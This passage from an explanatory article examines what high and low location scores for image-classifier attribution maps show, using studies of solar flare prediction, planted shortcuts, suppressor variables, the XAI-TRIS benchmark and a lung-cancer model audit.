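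A further step is to measure what the highlighted region contains. In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a solar active region will produce a flare of class C or above within 24 hours. They calculated 16 magnetic quantities, including total magnetic flux and measures of electric current and twist, inside the areas that the network's Grad-CAM maps highlighted, which they call model-focused regions. They calculated the same quantities inside two masks based on physics, one covering the whole active region and the other covering the polarity inversion line, where strong fields of opposite polarity meet and where physicists think many flares begin.

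They then trained three simpler classifiers to predict flares from the quantities alone. The table shows the true skill statistic, which is the share of flares predicted correctly plus the share of quiet cases predicted correctly, minus 1. A score of 0 means no skill, and 1 means perfect prediction.

| Classifier | Model-focused region | Whole active region | Polarity inversion line |
|---|---|---|---|
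| Small neural network | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Support vector machine | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The model-focused regions did about as well as the whole active region and better than the polarity inversion line. On a larger sample that included active regions without a clear inversion line, the model-focused and whole-region masks were again close, at 0.72 and 0.73 for the random forest. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the regions the network focuses on contain meaningful physical information.

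That seems right, but the size of the region may explain most of the result. The paper attributes the weaker results for the polarity inversion line to the small area of that mask. Several of the 16 quantities are totals, which grow with the area they cover, so a model-focused region could do well just by covering a large part of the active region. The study didn't test random regions of the same size, which would have shown whether the location of the model-focused region mattered. Even if that region contains predictive magnetic quantities, the network may be using something else in the same place.

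The study's second analysis comes closer to identifying a feature. For each highlighted area, it counted the pixels of strong positive and strong negative polarity and divided the difference by the total, giving 0 for an even mix and 1 for a single polarity. In active regions that went on to flare, the areas that raised the flare score clustered around 0.33, meaning one polarity covered about twice as many pixels as the other. The areas that lowered the score clustered near 1. This fits the physical view that complex, mixed fields are more likely to flare, but it is still a correlation. The network may be responding to other properties that come with mixed fields, such as strength or size. A more direct test would be to edit a magnetogram to change the polarity but not the position or strength of the field, then run the network again.

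The third premise is easiest to defend when the evaluator controls the data. In the images with shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds, for example, only the shape predicts the class. Evaluators can rarely guarantee this for real scans and photographs.

### Whether high-scoring maps help people

Some evaluators care less about the model's reasons than about whether the map helps its user. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 members of the public. Each participant saw a photograph, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and had to decide whether the label was correct. Some also saw an attribution map. Others also saw either a map from a separate network that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier, or the three most similar training images with the same label.

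| Participants saw | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday photographs, the differences between the three kinds of map weren't statistically significant, so a map made without the classifier helped about as much as a real attribution map. On dog breeds, participants who saw extremal perturbation maps, which are made by searching for the small part of the image that best supports the label, did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence. The heatmaps often marked a broad part of the dog's body without showing which feature distinguished the breed.

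The researchers also compared location scores with people's accuracy, image by image. For Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, the correlation was 0.22 with IoU and 0.21 with the pointing game. For the other combinations of method and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often made the right decision even when the map missed the object.

These correlations are weak, but the test probably understates the true relationship. It used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and only two people judged some combinations of image and map, so chance strongly affected the accuracy for any one image. The classifier was also right on only 73% of ordinary test images, far less often than current models, so the percentages in the table may not apply to current models. Several of the 2026 benchmarks described earlier still follow the practice that the study criticised,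 ranking attribution methods by the pointing game or IoU without testing whether people work better with the higher-scoring maps.

### The claim that a high score supports

A score well above a good control's supports the claim that, on images like those in the test, this method's attribution maps for this model highlight the marked region more than the control does. If the score also falls sharply when random numbers replace the model's weights, the placement of the highlights depends on what the model learned.

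To support a claim about the model, an evaluator has to change the input. Painting out the region, as with the cross in the X-ray example, can show that the output depends on something there. To find out what, the evaluator has to change one feature of the region and leave the rest alone, or test the model on images where the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label, such as those of waterbirds on land.

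## What a low score shows about the model

A low location score means the attribution map and the region of interest don't match well. This has four common causes: the model may be using a shortcut, the map may misrepresent a sound model, the region may omit evidence that the model properly uses, or the score may not suit the map's shape or resolution. Any of these can produce the same score. In the brain tumour study, for example, the map's peak missed the tumour in at least 87% of the pituitary scans, and the published scores don't show why.

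An easy first step is to cover the region and check whether the output changes. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites work by Haynes and colleagues in which covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not affect the performance of some COVID-19 classifiers. An attribution map that left the lungs blank would have been right about those classifiers. If covering the region does change the output, the model uses something there, and a map that leaves the region blank is wrong.

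### Planted shortcuts

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on photographs of cars and cats, with a white marker of 5 by 5 pixels added to the top-left corner of every car photograph. The network is 98% accurate on marked test images but only 63% accurate on clean ones, so it relies on the marker. The gradient map peaks at the marker in 96% of marked images, and the Grad-CAM map does so in 100%. A location score based on the car's outline would be very low because the network relies on the marker.

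On clean images, Grad-CAM still peaks in the empty corner 92% of the time and the gradient map 56% of the time. These peaks may be faithful even though they look like mistakes, because if a marker means "car", a missing marker is evidence for "cat".

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added a control that most such demonstrations lack. They placed a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs and trained three groups of networks. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first group's training data, on half of each in the second's, and on none in the third's. Only the first group could use the watermark as a shortcut. Those networks did use it, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 when the watermark predicted the class and 0.79 when it didn't.

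The attribution maps barely reflected this difference. In all three groups, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this relative importance, depending on the attribution method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or evenly distributed in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge filter that ignores the network gave similar results.

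Colour encoding mattered more than training. When the researchers reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had high values, the networks performed about as well as before, but two of the five methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. These methods weight a pixel's influence by its value, so bright areas tend to stand out under the usual encoding.

Some of the highlights may still be faithful. The networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on watermarked images (0.87 against 0.90), so the watermark affected their output. The networks trained on evenly distributed watermarks are a better test, because the watermark hardly changed their performance and their maps still highlighted it. The study did not include Grad-CAM, so it's unclear how far the result extends to coarser maps.

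A highlight on a suspicious object is only a reason to test whether the model relies on that object. The test is to change the object and keep everything else the same. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends this test for medical models because a network can encode a cue, such as the hospital or scanner, without relying on it.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

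Cues that the evaluator doesn't already know about are harder to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to another class. They counted the network as relying on the cue if this switched more than 85% of its predictions to the cue's class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

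The maps worked fairly well when the cue was visible and the researchers knew where to look. On hand X-rays with the tag, the structural similarity between the map and an ideal map of the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. The maps did poorly on the blurred background. They also gave false positives, because maps of the sound network highlighted the tag too, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61.

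To simulate an unknown cue, the researchers compared maps of the two networks on images without the tag. For three of the four methods, the similarity on hand X-rays was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's scale, so the maps differed. But someone auditing a single network has no sound copy to compare it with, and a difference between maps doesn't identify the cue.

The study also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the network with the shortcut, the median was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps raised doubts but didn't lead people to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only when people had been warned and used a method that tests for a named concept. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year,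 argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

More recent work has found cues that nobody planted, usually by combining maps with other evidence. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) changed the brightness of some chest X-rays of enlarged hearts and grouped the images by which of the network's inner units were most relevant. One group contained images with the planted change, and in another the network focused on a different type of black circle.

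Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example in *Auditing Sybil*. Sybil is a network that predicts a patient's risk of lung cancer over six years from one CT scan. As it runs, it computes attention weights for different parts of the scan. The researchers replaced each high-weight area with realistic content from an image generator and measured how the predicted risk changed.

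In one patient without cancer, two ECG electrodes on the chest accounted for half the risk Sybil predicted. In another scan, the most influential area contained what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown. Replacing randomly chosen parts of the lungs had almost no effect, so Sybil wasn't just reacting to any edit. Sybil's developers had trained its attention to match experts' outlines, but this evidently didn't stop it from using objects outside the body.

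This shows that a map can lead an evaluator to an unknown cue. However, the map here came from the model's attention weights, people had to recognise the objects, and only the replacement test showed that the objects mattered. The study also doesn't show how many other cues the attention weights missed.

If the evaluator suspects that a network relies on an attribute, such as the patient's sex, but doesn't know where it appears in the image, comparing several networks can help. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares the audited network with one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the attribute. The method ranks the regions of the image by average importance for each network. A shortcut is likely if the audited network's ranking resembles the attribute classifier's more than the balanced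 network's ranking does. This works even for differences that people can't see, but the evidence is a correlation between maps, and the evaluator still has to name the attribute.

### Maps that must be wrong

To show that a map is at fault, an evaluator needs a part of the image that the model can't be using. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, created such parts by arranging photographs in grids of four. They chose photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, then measured each map's mass accuracy, using the photograph of the explained class as the region of interest. A uniform map would score 0.25.

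In the simplest version, the network sees the whole grid, so a highlight on the wrong photograph may still be correct. In a grid with two breeds of dog, for example, features in the photograph of one breed counted as evidence for the other. The researchers therefore built a stricter version called DiFull, which processes each photograph separately, with its own classifier head and no connection to the other three. Any attribution outside the right photograph must therefore be an error by the attribution method.

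They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners. Grad-CAM highlighted both, even though only one could affect the score. It does this because it averages the gradient over the whole grid before applying it. Suppose a feature map has the values 1, 0, 0 and 1 in the four cells, and the gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives 0.25 to the first and last cells, and its mass accuracy is 0.5. Layer-CAM multiplies each cell's value by that cell's gradient, so it gives the last cell 0 and gets a mass accuracy of 1.

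DiFull can show that a method is wrong but not that it is right. Gradient methods score almost perfectly on it because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. But on the ordinary grid, most of them spread their positive attribution almost evenly over the four photographs when applied to the input pixels. RISE does poorly on both because its random masks often reveal irrelevant pixels along with relevant ones.

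The evaluator can't disconnect parts of an ordinary image in this way, and covering them is less reliable because, as Rao and colleagues note, a blank patch can still influence a network through its shape and position. A practical alternative is to apply a different attribution method to the same model and image. If the new map highlights the region, and covering the region changes the output, the old map was probably wrong.

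Attribution methods should explain the same part of the network when they are compared. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last few layers, which is easier than tracing a prediction back to the pixels. When the researchers applied integrated gradients to the final convolutional layer, it located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that a map is right, since several methods may be biased towards the same bright or sharp-edged objects.

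### Suppressor variables

A region can be incomplete because it leaves out ordinary context, such as the road under a car. It can also leave out a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the label but helps the model cancel noise in another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two inputs:

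x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Here z is the label, either 1 or −1, and η is random noise. The second input contains only noise, so nobody could predict the label from it. But subtracting it from the first input recovers the label exactly:

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = z

If z is −1 and η is 3, the first input is 2, which on its own looks like the positive class. Subtracting 3 gives the correct answer, −1.

The model's weights are 1 and −1, so a gradient map with absolute values gives both inputs the same importance. If the region of interest contains only x₁, the mass accuracy is 0.5, even though the model is perfect and the map correctly shows its weights.

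The score can be lower still. In a more general version, each input has its own noise, with spreads s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear model then has weights in the ratio:

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

If the correlation is 0.9 and the first input has twice as much noise as the second, the suppressor gets 1.8 times the weight of the informative input. The mass accuracy then falls to 1 / 2.8, or 0.36.

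*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good model would use the patient's sex to adjust the marker's level. A doctor who saw "sex" highlighted might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

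The background of a photograph can show how bright the scene is, which helps a model correct for the lighting on the object. An outline of the object would then exclude pixels the model has a good reason to use.

### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

In *XAI-TRIS*, the benchmark mentioned earlier for its earth mover's distance, Clark and colleagues tested how suppressors affect location scores. The images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain shapes made of four square blocks, one like a T and one like an L. There are four tasks:

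| Task | How the shapes determine the class |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T at the top left, or an L at the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes and positions, but multiplied with the background |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L in a random position and rotation |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, each lighter or darker than the background; the class depends on whether they match |

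Each task has three backgrounds: independent random noise, smoothed noise and ordinary photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a background pixel beside a shape carries information about the noise under the shape, which makes that pixel a suppressor. Each of the twelve datasets has 40,000 images.

The benchmark used a linear model, a simple neural network and a convolutional network, with average test accuracies between 86% and 100%. It compared 16 attribution methods with four maps that don't depend on the model: two edge filters, random values and the image itself.

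Location scores were lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise in most cases, as the suppressor explanation predicts. With smoothed noise, one edge filter scored higher than nearly every attribution method on moving shapes and XOR. No attribution method was best overall, and networks with similar accuracy sometimes had very different scores.

Smoothing also removed the fine edges from the background, which made the shapes much easier for an edge filter to find. The researchers adjusted the strength of the shapes to keep each task solvable. Moving shapes had a weight of 0.575 in independent noise and 0.375 in smoothed noise, so they were fainter in the images with suppressors. The XOR task used a weight of 0.1 for both, which makes it a fairer comparison. The benchmark is good evidence that correlated backgrounds lower location scores, but suppressors may not account for the whole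 drop.

### Whether highlighting a suppressor is an error

Clark, Wilming and their co-workers consider it an error to assign importance to suppressors. They argue that an input should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the practical reason that a method that highlights suppressors can't distinguish them from shortcuts, so it can't show a developer which features to remove. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* likewise aims to reduce the importance assigned to suppressors.

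For a linear model, a method can meet this standard by using the covariance between each input and the output instead of the weights. In the two-input example, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the mass accuracy rises from 0.5 to 1 without any change to the model.

The opposing view is that an attribution map should describe the model, and the model does use the suppressor. Setting x₂ to 0 in the numerical example changes the output from −1 to 2, which is the wrong class. Faithfulness tests that remove inputs would therefore count the suppressor as important. Chen and colleagues hold that being true to the model is best for most uses of explanations, though not all. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticises this preference for separating the model from the setting in which people use it.

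Another problem with the association rule is that it would fail on the XOR task if applied pixel by pixel. Each shape is equally likely to be light or dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. The rule would therefore treat every pixel as unimportant, even though the two shapes together determine the class. *XAI-TRIS* avoids this by also counting pixels as important if they are relevant by construction. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the general point that inputs can together carry information that none carries alone.

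The second view seems more useful for judging a model, because a map that hid x₂ would not reveal that the model breaks when x₂ is missing or corrupted. The first view is better for learning about a disease, since highlighting a suppressor suggests a connection that doesn't exist. A location score can't be used to decide between the two views, because the evaluator already chose one when deciding whether to include suppressors in the region.

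To distinguish suppressors from shortcuts, an evaluator can train a new model on the background alone. If this model predicts the label better than chance, the background contains a shortcut or legitimate context. If it does no better than chance, but replacing the background worsens the original model's predictions, a suppressor is more likely.

Distinguishing a shortcut from legitimate context takes knowledge of the task. No experiment can do it, because both predict the label and affect the output. In the Sybil audit, lung nodules contributed almost nothing to the predicted risk in many confirmed cancers. The researchers see this as a sign that Sybil ignores known lesions, but they also accept emphysema elsewhere in the lungs as a reasonable basis for a risk estimate. If only the nodules were outlined, attribution to either emphysema or ECG electrodes would count as a miss.

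### Scores that do not suit the map

*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) reports an IoU of 10% for CAM and 31% for Grad-CAM on synthetic images, compared with 87% and 91% for two methods that generate detailed maps with separate networks. It attributes the low scores to a lack of fine detail. That is plausible, but the maps also come from different kinds of networks, so resolution may not explain the entire gap.

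A coarse grid limits how high the IoU can be, even when the map highlights the right cells. Suppose a lesion measures 8 by 8 pixels and each cell of the map covers 16 by 16. If the lesion lies within one cell and the map highlights exactly that cell, the IoU is 64/256, or 0.25. If the lesion lies across the corner where four cells meet and the map highlights all four, the IoU is about 0.06.

To test for this cause, the evaluator can make an ideal map by shrinking the region's mask to the attribution map's grid and enlarging it in the same way as the attribution map, then compute its score. If the ideal map also scores 0.25, that is effectively the maximum. For scores that require full coverage, a second ideal map could highlight only the part of the region that the model is known to need.

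### The drowning study

Zeng and colleagues found low agreement between their networks' maps and the technologists' annotations, and concluded that the predictions might be unreliable. They suggested overfitting as a possible reason, since the training set had only 263 cases. But they didn't alter any images, so the study can't show whether the networks used evidence outside the annotations.

It also used only one attribution method, Score-CAM, which weights a network's feature maps by their effect on the class score. The attribution maps could therefore still be faulty.

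Differences between annotators explain only a small part of the disagreement between the maps and the annotations. One of the four annotators marked significantly smaller areas than the others, which lowered AlexNet's median IoU to 0.42, compared with 0.49 to 0.52 for the other three. However, all four followed the same rules, so any evidence the rules left out would be missing from every annotation. For example, they marked fluid in the airways only above the point where the windpipe divides.

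The strongest evidence is for a mismatch between the score and the maps, at least for Inception-ResNet-V2. Its highlights were so broad that its IoU of 0.14 could hardly have been higher. A map that highlighted the whole image would also score 0.14 if the annotations filled 14% of it. AlexNet's highlights, by contrast, were mostly inside the annotations after thresholding with Otsu's method, but they left most of the annotated area uncovered, as one would expect if the network needed only some of the signs of drowning.

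Two individual cases are more suggestive. In a drowning that VGG16 identified correctly, its map didn't highlight the fluid around the lungs that most annotators had marked. In one that it missed, the map highlighted dry airways but not the fluid-filled ones. The second map may well be faithful, since overlooking the fluid would explain the wrong answer. Replacing the fluid with normal tissue in scans that VGG16 classified correctly would show whether it normally uses fluid to identify drowning.

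### Matching the test to the cause

More than one cause can apply to the same map, so a positive result from one test doesn't rule out the others.

| Possible cause | Intervention | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a shortcut | Alter the background: remove the suspected cue, or add it to other images, without changing the region | The prediction follows the cue, and experts reject the cue as evidence |
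| The map is wrong | Alter the region, then swap the attribution method; use a disconnected grid to check the method itself | The output depends on the region, but only the new map highlights it; on the grid, the old method highlights disconnected images |
| The region omits proper evidence | Alter the omitted area, then redraw the region to include it | The output depends on that area, experts accept it as context or as a way to cancel noise, and the score rises |
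| The score does not suit the map | Score an ideal map with the same resolution | The ideal map also scores low |
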